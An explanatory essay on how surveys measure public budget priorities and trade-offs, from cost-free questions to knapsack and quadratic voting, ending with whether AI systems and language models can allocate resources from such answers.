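Respondents don't state q, the amount they want, so the researchers infer it from the pattern of answers. If households with a higher tax price are less likely to say "more" than otherwise similar households, the amount people want must fall as the price rises. Answers from a single district could show only how the effect of price compares with the effect of income. To measure either effect in dollars, the researchers also needed answers from districts that spent different amounts.

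In the simplest version, which uses only income and tax price, the estimated coefficients are 0.217 for income, −0.150 for tax price and −0.261 for what the district already spends. Dividing the first two by the size of the third gives the elasticities:

0.217 ÷ 0.261 = 0.83 for income

−0.150 ÷ 0.261 = −0.57 for tax price

A household with 10% more income would want about 8% more spending per pupil, and one with a 10% higher tax price would want nearly 6% less.

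These figures are much less certain than they look. The sample had just under 1,000 homeowners in only about 100 districts, so the estimate for existing spending is imprecise, with a standard error (0.216) nearly as large as the estimate itself. Both elasticities are calculated by dividing by that estimate. Controlling for characteristics such as education also lowers the income figure, because people with more education tend both to earn more and to want more spent on schools.

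Unlike the percentages alone, this method gives an exchange rate between school spending and the household's own money. A household that is satisfied with its schools at a tax price of 50 cents values the last dollar per pupil at about 50 cents. To compare schools with roads, researchers would have to estimate the same rate for roads. In later work, Bergstrom, Rubinfeld and colleagues used these valuations to test whether districts spend efficiently, which requires households' valuations of a little more education to add up to its cost.

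The Michigan survey doesn't strictly show what cost-free answers can do, because the follow-up named a tax. Like the ISSP question that Caplan criticised, it also didn't mention tax cuts to people who wanted less spending. The model assumes that people know roughly what their district spends and what more would cost them, which is doubtful. Families who care about schools may also move to districts that spend more on them, which would distort the comparison between districts. The later work tries to correct for this.

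### "More" depends on what the government already spends

The Michigan researchers needed to know each district's budget because "more" means more than now. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, applied the same idea to changes in American opinion over time. He treats the answer to a "too much, too little or about right" question as a relative preference:

R = P* − P

P* is the public's preferred level of policy and P is the current level. Suppose the public prefers a defence budget of $300 billion. When the government spends $250 billion, people want more spending. If it raises the budget to $320 billion, they want less, though their preferred level hasn't changed. Wlezien compares the public to a thermostat, which signals for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it reaches the right temperature.

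Cost-free answers can seriously mislead anyone who reads them as a ranking of programmes. Suppose people want £100 billion for hospitals and £3 billion for libraries, and the government spends £105 billion and £2 billion. Most would say "too much" on hospitals and "too little" on libraries, so libraries would top the poll. Yet the same people would probably close every library before they closed the hospitals. The answers show where people want the next pound to go, which is useful to a finance minister, but they don't show how much people value each programme as a whole.

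Wlezien tested the idea on answers from 1973 to 1991, mostly from the General Social Survey, about defence and five social programmes: big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare. Between a quarter and a half of people said spending was "about right", so he measured the balance between the others by subtracting the share who said "too much" from the share who said "too little". He compared changes in this figure with changes in the money Congress approved, adjusted for inflation, from 1977 to 1991. Public demand for further increases fell when Congress approved more money and rose when it approved less.

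The preferred level of spending can also change. For defence, Wlezien used Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union as a rough measure of how much defence they thought they needed. On welfare, Wlezien and Soroka point out that American spending rose over time while demand for further increases stayed fairly flat. If the public reacts like a thermostat, the amount it wanted must also have been rising, though the answers alone don't show this.

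These results are also some of the best evidence for cost-free questions. The questions didn't mention a trade-off between defence and social programmes, yet when demand for defence spending rose, demand for social spending tended to fall. This suggests that people considered the budget when they answered, but a general swing between left and right would produce the same pattern. Net support for the five social programmes moved very closely with a broad index of liberal and conservative opinion (a correlation of 0.97), so much of any year's change in support for one programme, such as the environment, probably has little to do with that programme.

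Wlezien claims that the thermostat pattern holds for defence and for social programmes taken together, which is a weaker claim than that opinion on schools follows the schools budget. Later research by Soroka and Wlezien, described in Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, found that the public adjusts in most issue areas and that television and newspapers usually show accurately where policy is heading. Good Authority's *How government spending moves public opinion it depends on redistribution* adds that the reaction depends on how far the spending redistributes income.

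The theory requires only that some people want more than others and that they notice roughly what the government does. People don't each need to have a budget in mind, a requirement that Wlezien says "would border on the absurd". A post from the LSE discusses whether "about right" means that policy matches what people prefer. That depends on whether they know what the policy is. Americans who overestimate foreign aid can answer "too much" even when they would give it a larger share of the budget than it actually gets.

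## How can surveys elicit priorities under a fixed budget?

An answer of "too little" doesn't show what someone would give up, but researchers can ask people to choose within a fixed limit. According to American City & County's *When budget surveys fall short*, Mark Robbins and Bill Simonsen, who study local government, argue that people seem to accept "any government services that don't offend them" when they face no budget constraint and don't see what their choices cost. The methods below differ in whether people share out pounds, projects or votes.

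### Dividing a pie

In a budget pie task, the respondent gets a circle that stands for all the money, or a round sum such as £100, and divides it among a list of programmes. Researchers then average the amounts given to each programme. Each person's amounts add up to the full budget, so the averages do too. Separate questions about each programme don't guarantee that.

Suppose a respondent dividing £100 among public services gives hospitals £45, police £25, nurseries £20 and roads £10. If the government now spends £60 of every £100 on hospitals, she has cut their share by a quarter. She may want that, or she may think hospitals now get £30 and believe she is raising their share. Researchers can't tell which unless they show her the current split or ask her to guess it.

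A pie also reveals little about exchange rates between kinds of spending. If the respondent divided the money carefully, the last pound for hospitals is worth as much to her as the last pound for roads, even though one slice is more than four times the size of the other. Otherwise she would have moved a pound between them. Her answer doesn't show how much she would mind if the government moved £10 from one to the other. She also can't ask for a total of £110.

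In *Allocating government budgets according to citizen preferences*, Soguel, Caperchione and Cohen (2020) tested in several countries whether people divide a budget at random. They found that context and personal characteristics significantly influenced how people divided the money, which is evidence against random answers. But people can be consistent without knowing much about budgets.

In a 2015 interactive budgeting questionnaire by the political scientist Adam Bonica, respondents see the current American federal budget and move money between spending areas on a computer, while taxes and the deficit stay fixed. Researchers learn which areas each person would expand or cut, and by how much. However, someone who would pay more tax for better schools has to take the money from another programme, so the task understates how much more they want the government to spend.

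### Choosing between two balanced budgets

Barnes, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2022), in *Measuring Attitudes toward Public Spending Using a Multivariate Tax Summary Experiment*, asked respondents only to compare two budgets. They wanted an easier task because few people understand existing government spending. They point out that Bonica's participants were a convenience sample of American undergraduates, which leaves it unclear whether the general public could do Bonica's task.

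British taxpayers receive an annual summary of how the government spends their tax. A 2018 survey showed people a simplified version, with 15 categories in pounds, for somebody with roughly the median taxpayer's income. A computer then created an alternative budget, raising total tax in a third of the proposals, lowering it in a third and leaving it alone in the rest. The computer also changed three spending categories by random amounts that added up to the change in tax. Respondents chose the current budget, the alternative or "not sure", and did this five times with different alternatives. These budgets balanced in pounds, unlike Bremer and Bürgisser's packages.

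Barnes and colleagues then worked back from the choices to the budgets people would prefer. They assumed that each person has a preferred amount for every category and likes a budget less the further it is from those amounts:

u(B) = −Σ wⱼ (Bⱼ − pⱼ)²

Bⱼ is what budget B spends on category j, pⱼ is the amount the person prefers, and wⱼ is how much a deviation from that amount matters to them. People choose whichever budget, current or alternative, has a clearly higher u, and answer "not sure" if the two values are close.

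Suppose there are only two categories, health and defence, with equal weights. The government takes £1,000 from a taxpayer for health and £400 for defence, and she would prefer £1,100 and £300. The current budget differs from her preference by £100 in each category, so it scores −(100² + 100²) = −20,000. Moving £50 from defence to health would reduce each difference to £50 and score −5,000, so she accepts it. Moving £250 would increase each difference to £150 and score −45,000, so she rejects it, even though she wants a change in that direction. She would accept any shift from defence to health of less than £200. Because the proposals vary in size, the pattern of acceptances and refusals shows roughly what the preferred amounts are.

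Five choices are too few to find one person's preferred amounts in 13 categories. So the researchers assumed that these amounts follow a bell curve across the population, and used everyone's answers together to estimate the averages, the spread and the links between categories. The figures reported here are the averages.

| Category | Preferred change from current spending |
|---|---|
| Housing and utilities | +19% |
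| Environment | +17% |
| Health | +15% |
| Pensions | +13% |
| Education | +11% |
| Criminal justice | +7% |
| Welfare | +7% |
| Transport | +5% |
| Defence | +3% |
| Business and industry | −12% |
| Culture | −15% |
| Overseas aid | −55% |
| EU budget | −58% |

According to Barnes and colleagues, these changes together imply that British taxpayers would accept a 7% rise in tax, or £350 for somebody who pays £5,000. People under 35 wanted taxes to rise by about 2% on average, and people aged 55 and over by about 14%, which is the opposite of the age pattern many commentators expect.

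The table ranks categories by percentage. A ranking in pounds would look different, because a 19% rise in a budget of £100 is £19, while a 15% rise in a budget of £1,000 is £150. The estimates still allow a rough exchange rate between categories. Barnes and colleagues found that the weights were very close to inversely proportional to current spending, so under their formula the value of the next pound in a category is proportional to the percentage rise that people want there. A person with average preferences would therefore value an extra pound for health about as much as £1.36 for education (15 ÷ 11). This holds only near the current budget, since each extra pound is worth less as spending approaches the preferred amount.

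When the researchers used only the proposals that left tax unchanged, the categories kept similar relative positions, but the preferred amounts shrank to roughly fit within existing spending. The total people wanted therefore depended on whether the proposals could include tax rises.

Barnes and colleagues also tested the method on new respondents, who compared the current budget with one built from the estimates. They predicted that 73% would support the new budget, but 58% did, which they called a "moderate success" by criteria they had set in advance. One reason for the gap may be that the new budget changed all the categories, whereas the original proposals changed three. Another may be that the model gives the current budget no advantage for being familiar, although Hansen found that Americans strongly favoured the status quo. Still, a majority chose a package that named both a tax rise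 and what it would pay for. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not stop people promising more in a survey than they would really pay.

The formula also rules out some reasonable opinions because it treats a person's preferred spending on each category as independent of spending on the others. It therefore can't represent the people in Bremer and Bürgisser's welfare survey, whose choice between cutting childcare and cutting pensions depended on where the money went.

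### Picking projects that fit

Some governments use participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. It began in Brazil as a radical programme to rebuild democracy after dictatorship. According to TASC's *Participatory Budgeting in Europe* (2026), in Europe it generally means choosing projects for discretionary spending, often from ideas that the public submits.

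With a knapsack ballot, each voter picks any set of projects whose total cost fits the budget. The name comes from the puzzle of packing a bag with limited space. Suppose a town has £100,000 and 100 voters. Of these, 55 most want a playground, then a new library roof, but would rather have the playground than the roof and a cycle lane together. The other 45 most want the roof, then the cycle lane. The table compares knapsack ballots with ballots on which voters tick their two favourite projects.

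| Project | Cost | Knapsack votes | Votes for two favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | £70,000 | 55 | 55 |
| Library roof | £50,000 | 45 | 100 |
| Cycle lane | £40,000 | 45 | 45 |
| Street trees | £10,000 | 100 | 0 |

On the knapsack ballot, voters who pick the playground have £30,000 left, which is enough only for the trees. Those who pick the roof and the cycle lane have £10,000 left and also add the trees. If the town funds projects in order of votes and skips any it can no longer afford, it pays for the trees and the playground. With the other ballot, the same voters with the same wishes get completely different projects, because the town pays for the roof, cannot then afford the playground, and builds the cycle lane.

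The knapsack ballot makes people stay within the budget, so nobody can vote for both the playground and the roof, as 55 people do on the other ballot. But the trees come top because they fit into everybody's leftover money, not because anyone wants them most. The votes therefore depend on a project's cost as well as its popularity. They also don't show strength of feeling, since 45 people who badly need the library roof count the same as 45 who slightly prefer it.

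Researchers can compare ballots like these using real votes. *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, by Gelauff and Goel, presents data from an online platform that has served more than 150 budgeting processes. The data cover knapsack ballots, rankings and ballots on which people approve a limited number of projects. Some voters used two formats in the same process, so researchers can see whether a person's choices change with the ballot while the projects and stakes stay the same.

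### Buying votes with credits

Quadratic voting is designed to measure how strongly people feel. Each person gets a fixed number of credits to buy votes for or against several proposals, and n votes on one proposal cost n² credits. With 100 credits, someone can buy 8 votes on one proposal for 64 credits and 6 on another for 36, or 10 votes on a single proposal.

When casting n votes on an issue takes n² credits, people have a reason to spread their votes in proportion to how much they care. Suppose someone with 100 credits values each vote for nurseries at 4 and each vote for roads at 3. Eight votes for nurseries and six for roads use all 100 credits and give her 4 × 8 + 3 × 6 = 50, the highest total she can reach. Ten votes for nurseries alone give 40, and seven for each give 49. The best ratio of votes, 8 to 6, matches the ratio of her values, 4 to 3. If each vote took one credit, she would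 do best to put all 100 into nurseries, and researchers would learn only that nurseries came first.

Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) compared quadratic voting with a Likert scale, the ordinary rating scale from strong opposition to strong support, in *Quadratic voting in the wild*. In February 2016, they asked registered American voters about ten proposals, including a higher minimum wage, a ban on abortion and equal pay for women. About 1,100 people used a seven-point scale, a similar number bought votes with 100 credits, and a third group did both. People with credits changed their answers about five times on average, compared with once on the rating scale. Their answers also bunched less at the extremes. On equal pay, for instance, ratings piled up at the supportive end, while votes spread fairly evenly around a middle value.

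Part of that spread comes from the budget limit. Three votes on each of ten proposals use 90 credits, so nobody can take an extreme position on everything. Even people who bought votes at random would have produced less bunching. Researchers have to compare the answers with behaviour to find out whether the spread means anything.

In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) surveyed 3,551 American citizens in 2018, randomly giving them a rating scale, a rating scale followed by a question on how important each issue was to them personally, or quadratic voting. Everyone also had a chance of winning $100 and could pledge part of it to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. The researchers later discovered that their funding rules barred political donations, so they paid the winners in full, but participants didn't know this when they made their choices.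 Four months after the survey, some of the participants could write to their senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

Quadratic votes predicted the donations better than ordinary ratings did. The question about importance helped, but less consistently. Votes also better predicted how much people wrote about abortion. For the minimum wage, their advantage almost disappeared when the researchers analysed all the outcomes together. On equal pay, men and women gave similar ratings, but the proposals' strongest supporters in votes were more likely to be women, who stood to gain.

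These results support using quadratic voting to find out who cares about an issue. They are less useful for public budgets. Respondents have limited credits, but they can still vote for more nurseries, more roads and lower taxes in the same survey. If the proposals don't mention what each would cost, the questions are still cost-free, and the credits only limit how strongly respondents can express their views. The 8 votes for nurseries and 6 for roads compare the specific proposals in the survey, perhaps 50,000 nursery places and a national repair scheme, so they don't measure the value of one more place or one more mile of road.

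Votes are also hard to compare between people, because someone who cares deeply about every issue gets the same 100 credits as someone who barely cares about any. Three votes from one may reflect stronger preferences than three from the other. The problem would continue in real elections. Kaplow and Kominers (2017) argue in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?* that people there may buy quite different numbers of votes from those the theory predicts.

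### What a harder task costs

Quadratic voting takes more explaining than a rating scale. Quarfoot and colleagues first showed people a 90-second video, and voting then took 132 seconds, compared with 102 seconds for the ratings. Completion rates were 65% and 68%, a gap that could be due to chance. But Cavaillé and colleagues found that 6% of people dropped out with quadratic voting, compared with 1% with the other methods. Including duplicate responses, they lost 10% of their data with quadratic voting and 4% with the others. They found no sign that party or ideology predicted who dropped out.

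Some people stay in a survey but stop trying. In the tax summary experiment, some respondents answered "not sure" to all five comparisons, and people without a degree did so more often. Respondents who answered "not sure" more often also spent less time on the survey, which suggests that they were disengaged rather than weighing two close options. Removing people who were unsure every time made little difference to the estimates, so they probably did not distort the average. But a stable average can still poorly represent the views of people who never engaged with the questions.

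A longer explanation can also change opinions. The tax summary gives people figures that most voters lack, but Stanley and Hartman (2017), in *Tax preferences, fiscal transparency and the meaning of welfare*, argue that such summaries may reduce support for public spending if they make existing redistribution look unfair. They single out "welfare" as a controversial label. A researcher who uses the official summary as a baseline measures what people think after reading its categories and labels. The figures also leave out what the money buys, so someone who sees that health spending would rise by £150 doesn't know whether that means shorter waiting times or higher wages.

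### Starting points, labels and headlines

In budget exercises, people tend to stay near the budget they start with. Dille describes an experiment by Whitney Afonso and Zachary Mohr (2024) with an online simulator based on a real city budget. Some participants began with a surplus of $72.8 million and others with a deficit of the same size. Those who began with a surplus made fewer and smaller changes than those who began with a deficit, and they often submitted budgets with unrealistically large surpluses.

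Some participants who were about to submit a surplus saw a message explaining that state law requires a balanced budget. After reading it, they made more changes, especially to taxes and other revenue and less so to spending. If the city had taken the budgets as what residents want, it might have concluded that people in the surplus group wanted to save tens of millions of dollars, when many had probably just left the starting figures alone. The participants were younger than the general population and more often women, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

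Experience with budgets doesn't prevent such errors. Overmans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2025), in *Understanding Micro-Level Budgeting Behavior*, ran five experiments with 1,825 municipal politicians in the Netherlands who make budget decisions. The politicians were influenced by numbers they had just seen (anchoring) and by irrelevant budget labels. They also overspent on items that attracted media attention or were framed as gains. Infographics showed some promise for improving their judgment.

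Li et al. repeated the experiment in participatory budgeting in China. Initial figures again affected how people allocated money. People also followed others' choices and generally favoured projects that produced gains. Li et al. found no significant evidence that irrelevant labels mattered or that people gave extra weight to losses. Anchoring on initial figures has the most consistent support of these biases, since it appeared both among Dutch politicians and in the Chinese study. The others may depend on the country, the kind of participant or the exact task.

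Researchers can measure the effect of a starting point by varying it at random. One group could begin with the current budget, another with equal shares, and another with a budget from ten years ago. If all three end up with similar priorities, the starting point doesn't matter much. Otherwise, the range of their answers is more useful than any single average. The American parents who set their income tax with a slider all began at 15%, so the researchers could not check this.

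### Does a reminder of scarcity turn a rating into a trade-off?

A simpler approach is to remind people that resources are limited and ask them to rate how important different gains are. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) did this with 2,068 British adults in August 2025. A social welfare function is a rule for adding up everybody's wellbeing that determines how much a gain for an unhappy person counts compared with the same gain for a happy one.

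Respondents rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and saw how the rest of the country had answered. The researchers asked them to think about public policy and explained that some groups would have to take priority because resources were limited. They then set the value of moving someone from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate the importance of each higher step. The median answer was 83 for a move from 3 to 4, 72 from 5 to 6, 50 from 8 to 9 and 49 from 9 to 10.

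Layard and Oparina summarised the answers with a formula in which the value of a one-point gain is proportional to U^−α, where U is the person's starting point. If α is 0, everybody's gains count equally, and a larger α gives more weight to gains for the unhappy. They estimated α at 0.48. If a gain from a starting point of 2 is worth 100, a gain from 9 is therefore worth 100 × (2 ÷ 9)^0.48, or about 49, which matches the median answer.

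The ratings can change which policy is chosen. In the researchers' example, two policies cost the same, but one moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3 and the other moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9. If every gain counts equally, the second policy is better because it helps more people. With the public's weights, the first policy scores 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 and the second scores 1,500 × 50 = 75,000. The second policy would have to help 2,000 people to match the first.

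The ratings look like exchange rates, but the question was still cost-free. People could set every slider to 100, because a high rating for one group took nothing from the others, and the reminder didn't mention any sacrifice. The fixed value of 100 does make people compare one gain with another, which goes further than asking how important wellbeing is. But somebody who answers 50 may mean "moderately important" rather than "half as important". To find out, the researchers could ask people to choose between helping 1,000 people move from 2 to 3 and helping 2,000 move from 8 to 9. If the ratings are true exchange rates, people who answered 50 should find that choice difficult.

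Layard and Oparina compare their results from ratings with those of Cooper and colleagues (2026), who asked 300 British adults to choose between certain outcomes and gambles on life satisfaction. In the gambles, moving one person from 2 to 4 was worth as much as moving roughly 8 to 50 people from 8 to 10, depending on how the researchers combined the answers, compared with fewer than two people in the ratings. Some of the difference may come from people's dislike of risk, which affects gambles but not ratings.

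Another problem was that about 21% of respondents said the questions made no sense to them. People who struggled with the questions tended to give every step the same value. The estimated α was −0.10 among respondents who said the questions made no sense and 0.61 among those who said they made complete sense. Someone who believes that all gains matter equally would also give every step the same value, so researchers can't tell from the ratings alone whether a respondent held that view or was confused. The slider also stopped at 100, so nobody could rate a gain for happier people above the benchmark.

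Asking for sums of money doesn't solve the problem if the sums don't have to fit a budget. *Quantifying Preferences for Redistribution* (Singhal, 2021) used a 1996 survey that asked people in seven countries how much tax someone on each of four incomes should pay. The answers were sensible in many ways. Nearly 87% wanted higher earners to pay a larger share of their income, and 99% left people with more money after tax as their income rose. But the rates people preferred were often more than 10 percentage points below the actual ones. The survey didn't ask what the government should stop doing, so we can't tell whether people wanted a smaller state or hadn't considered the lost revenue.

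Importance ratings are still useful. They helped predict donations in Cavaillé and colleagues' experiment, and they are easier to collect than quadratic votes. A reminder may also make people think harder about priorities. However, answers show what people would give up only if the task requires them to give something up.

### What each method recovers

No method here measures the level of support, the order of priorities and the exchange rate together without extra assumptions. Contingent valuation, which asks people to vote at a stated price, is the better choice for finding out whether the public would pay for one particular plan.

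| Method | Level | Order | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget pie | Only if people know what the government spends now | Yes, by size of slice | Only at the split each person chooses |
| Bonica's questionnaire | Yes, as the share who would expand each area within a fixed total | Yes, by size of change | Only at the split each person chooses |
| Barnes and colleagues' balanced budgets | Yes, for a whole budget and its tax bill | Yes, by preferred change | Roughly, near the current budget and if the model is right |
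| Knapsack voting | Yes, as the share who would fund a project within the limit | Partly, because cheap projects gain votes | No, only which set of projects people prefer |
| Quadratic voting | Yes, for proposals with no cost named | Yes, by votes | Between proposals as worded, not between pounds |
| Importance ratings with a reminder | No | Yes | Only if people use the numbers as ratios |

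## Could an AI system allocate resources from cost-free answers?

An AI system that divides up a budget has to decide how much of one thing to give up for more of another. Cost-free answers are cheap to collect and go back decades, but a small example shows why a system can't learn public priorities from them alone.

Suppose the towns of Alderton and Birchley each have 100 units of money to divide between health (H) and parks (P). Everyone in a town values its budget in the same way:

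value = a·ln H + b·ln P

The logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit worth a little less than the one before. The weights a and b represent how much the town cares about each service. They are 0.8 for health and 0.2 for parks in Alderton, and 0.5 for each in Birchley.

One more unit of health adds about a/H to the value, and one more unit of parks adds about b/P. Both amounts are always above zero, so if a pollster asks whether people want more health spending and names no cost, everyone in both towns says yes. Everyone also says yes to more spending on parks, so the polls in the two towns look identical.

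The two towns have different best budgets. A town gains by moving money into health as long as a/H is larger than b/P, and should stop when the two are equal. When H and P add up to 100, that happens at H = 100a and P = 100b, which is 80/20 for Alderton and 50/50 for Birchley. A system with only the poll results would have to give both towns the same budget. A 50/50 split would leave Alderton as badly off as if it had lost about 17 of its 100 units and divided the rest in the best way. An 80/20 split would leave Birchley as badly off as if it had lost 20 units and done the same.

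A single trade-off question can distinguish the towns. The pollster asks whether people would accept k fewer units of parks for one more unit of health, starting from a 50/50 split. They gain a/50 and lose k·b/50, so they accept until k reaches a/b. That limit is 4 in Alderton (0.8 ÷ 0.2) and 1 in Birchley (0.5 ÷ 0.5).

| Question, starting from 50/50 | Alderton | Birchley |
|---|---|---|
| More spending on health? | Yes | Yes |
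| More spending on parks? | Yes | Yes |
| One more unit of health for two fewer of parks? | Yes | No |
| Best split of 100 units | 80/20 | 50/50 |

The limits of 4 and 1 are exact only for very small changes. For a whole unit of health, they are about 3.8 and 0.98, because each unit of parks people give up is worth slightly more than the one before.

The problem doesn't depend on the logarithm, because any public that wants more of everything gives the same cost-free answers, however it weighs one service against another. The formula does matter when a system uses k to calculate a whole budget. If value rose with the square root of spending instead, Alderton's answer of 4 would imply a best split of about 94/6. A real survey would therefore have to ask the question from several starting points to show which formula fits.

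Real polls give different percentages for different programmes, and an AI system could use them as scores to set a budget. In Bremer and Bürgisser's three-country survey, 88% wanted more spending on education, 75% on childcare and 73% on training for the unemployed. Two simple ways of using these scores produce budgets that respondents did not ask for. If the system multiplied each programme's money by its support and maximised the total, it would spend everything on education, because every extra euro there adds 0.88 no matter how much education already has. If it divided an extra €100 million in proportion to support, training would get €31 million, even though adding training to a balanced package made the package less popular.

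### Who gets the kidney, and who gets the food

Some AI projects have asked people to make trade-offs about scarce resources. One concerns kidney exchanges. A patient may have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but isn't a medical match. An exchange swaps donors between such pairs, and algorithms choose the swaps in countries including the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Sometimes several sets of swaps would produce the same number of transplants, so the algorithm needs a way to choose between them.

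In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used the public's judgments to break such ties. They first asked 100 people which patient characteristics a policy should consider, and the most common answers were age, health behaviour such as drinking, and general health. Another 289 people then saw all 28 possible pairs of eight imaginary patients and decided which patient in each pair should receive a single kidney. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problem won 94% of these comparisons, while a 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission won 6%.

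The researchers turned the choices into a score, p, for each patient, using a model in which the chance that people choose patient i over patient j is

pᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The top patient scored 1 and the second scored 0.236, so the model predicts that 81% of people (1 ÷ 1.236) would choose the top patient over the second. Freedman and colleagues warn against concluding that saving the top patient is worth as much as saving four patients like the second, because the scores measure how many people agree on a choice, not how much better they think it is. If everybody slightly preferred one patient, that patient's score would be far higher than the other's.

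Every question involved scarcity, but none had people compare different numbers of patients, such as two of one type against three of another. The researchers therefore wisely used the scores only to break ties between solutions that already gave the largest possible number of transplants. The other seven patients' scores add up to only 0.48, so an algorithm that used the scores to decide whom to save would give the top patient a kidney even if the other seven all went without.

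In simulations of five years of matching, the algorithm with tie-breaking found donors for about 62% of pairs, the same as the ordinary algorithm, but it matched the top type of patient nearly twice as often as the bottom type. When the researchers replaced the scores with almost equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the results hardly changed. An order was enough to break ties because the size of the scores never affected how many people got a kidney. Dividing money between hospitals and parks takes more than an order, because the size of the weights decides the amounts.

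*WeBuildAI* (2019) describes a project that went further, with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. The researchers asked the charity's staff, volunteers, donors and recipients to choose repeatedly between two organisations that could receive a donation. The organisations differed in several ways at once, including the length of the drive, the poverty of the neighbourhood and the time since the last donation. Because only one could have the food, people had to weigh these factors against each other. A model trained on their choices therefore contains exchange rates, such as how many more minutes of driving a person would accept to reach a poorer neighbourhood.

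Like Alderton and Birchley, the participants shared some priorities but disagreed about how to balance them. They all gave priority to poorer neighbourhoods and to places with less access to food, and every group counted distance among its three most important factors. But the charity's staff gave much more weight to travel time and the date of the last donation than to anything else, while donors, recipients and volunteers tended to weigh nearly all the factors about equally. A survey with the questions "Should food go to poorer areas?" and "Should drivers have short journeys?" would probably have found agreement on both and missed this difference.

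Once everyone's exchange rates were known, someone still had to decide whose rates should count. In the researchers' system, each person's model ranks the possible recipients and awards them points by rank. All but one participant thought the groups should have different amounts of influence. On average they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The system then shows the top twelve organisations to a human dispatcher, who makes the final decision. Only about 15 people took part in the later stages, so the project shows only that the method can work in a small organisation whose members know the problem well. A national budget would involve far more people, who would know much less about the problem.

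### Language models that vote and divide budgets

Other researchers have given budget decisions to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and compared the results with people's choices. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) used the votes of 180 university students on 24 possible projects in Zurich. The students knew that the city had 60,000 francs to spend and that each project cost 5,000 or 10,000. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, which newer models have since overtaken.

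The ballots listed prices but did not make voters stay within the budget. All 24 projects together cost 180,000 francs, three times the 60,000-franc budget, and at least one student approved all of them on the ballot that allowed unlimited approvals. Another ballot asked for exactly five projects. Even five of the most expensive projects cost only 50,000 francs in total, so nobody could exceed the budget, and choosing a cheaper project did not let a voter add another.

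This probably explains why the students were the least cost-conscious voters in the study. They gave more votes to the 10,000-franc projects than to the 5,000-franc ones, while LLaMA-2 tended to choose cheaper projects. Yang and colleagues suggest that language models could help people take costs into account. But if a model picks cheap projects when the students didn't, its choices may not reflect what they want. To find out whether the students would still choose the expensive projects if the money came out of their own allowance, the researchers would need a ballot with a spending limit, such as the knapsack ballot.

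The researchers compared rankings of the projects using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. GPT-4's ranking had a τ of 0.39 with the students' ranking. This rose to 0.54 when the researchers told the model about each student's interests, district and concern about cost. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.54 means that two rankings put about 77% of pairs of projects in the same order. The students' rankings on different ballots had an average τ of 0.81 with each other, or about 90% of pairs.

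Reordering or renumbering the project list also changed the models' collective results, although each answer came with a convincing explanation. On a ballot that gave each voter ten points, LLaMA-2 often handed out more than ten. Newer models may well avoid these mistakes, but a team that uses one to divide a budget should at least test whether it keeps to the total and whether shuffling the list changes the answer.

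*Generative AI voting* (2024) examines similar inconsistencies in participatory budgeting, both between AI and human choices and between an AI's choices on different ballots. According to its full title, fair collective choice is resilient to them. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025) also uses participatory budgeting, in this case to infer preferences. A good voting rule can limit the damage from errors in individual votes, but it cannot add information about trade-offs that the ballots didn't collect.

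In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had Claude, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok distribute a hypothetical social budget over twelve areas of spending in Spain and in Germany. Dividing a budget is a real trade-off, because more for one area leaves less for the others. But the answers come from the models rather than from voters, so on their own they can't show whether Spaniards or Germans would accept the same split. The researchers note that few studies have systematically measured how different models allocate public resources.

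### A public constitution with no trade-offs

The AI company Anthropic has trained a model on principles chosen by the public. Its method, Constitutional AI, trains a language model with a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports how 1,002 American adults helped write one. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add statements of their own. After the researchers removed duplicates and unclear statements, 275 remained.

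This project had the same problem as a cost-free poll, though it was not about money. Voting for one statement did not limit how people could vote on the others. People could agree both that the AI should be as helpful as possible to the user and that it should never give information without high confidence, although a chatbot will sometimes have to choose between giving a useful answer that may be wrong and giving no answer.

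To decide which statements went into the constitution, the researchers sorted participants by opinion into two groups and multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, which was high enough for inclusion. If 98% and 70% agree, the score is 0.686, which was too low. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, though the multiplication gives the smaller group some protection because a statement it strongly opposes will fail. Neither group could say which of two accepted principles should give way.

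The researchers openly say that they included principles independently of each other, left the trade-offs to the model, and gave every statement equal weight, although some probably matter more to people. They also found little disagreement. On a typical statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was about 75 points, for example 87.5% agreeing and 12.5% disagreeing. The researchers see this as a sign of common ground across party lines. Some of it surely is, but people in Alderton and Birchley agree on every cost-free question and still want different budgets. Asking the participants to choose between helpfulness and caution in particular conversations would test how much they agree on trade-offs.

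The resulting model was as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. So public votes without trade-offs can improve a system, because most conversations don't bring the principles into conflict. A fixed budget is different because spending more on one item leaves less for the others.

### Can a model predict the answers instead?

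If language models could predict how people would answer a survey, a government could ask about thousands of possible budgets without interviewing anyone. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Park and others in which language models simulated more than 1,000 real people using interviews with them. The simulations matched the people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would match 68%.

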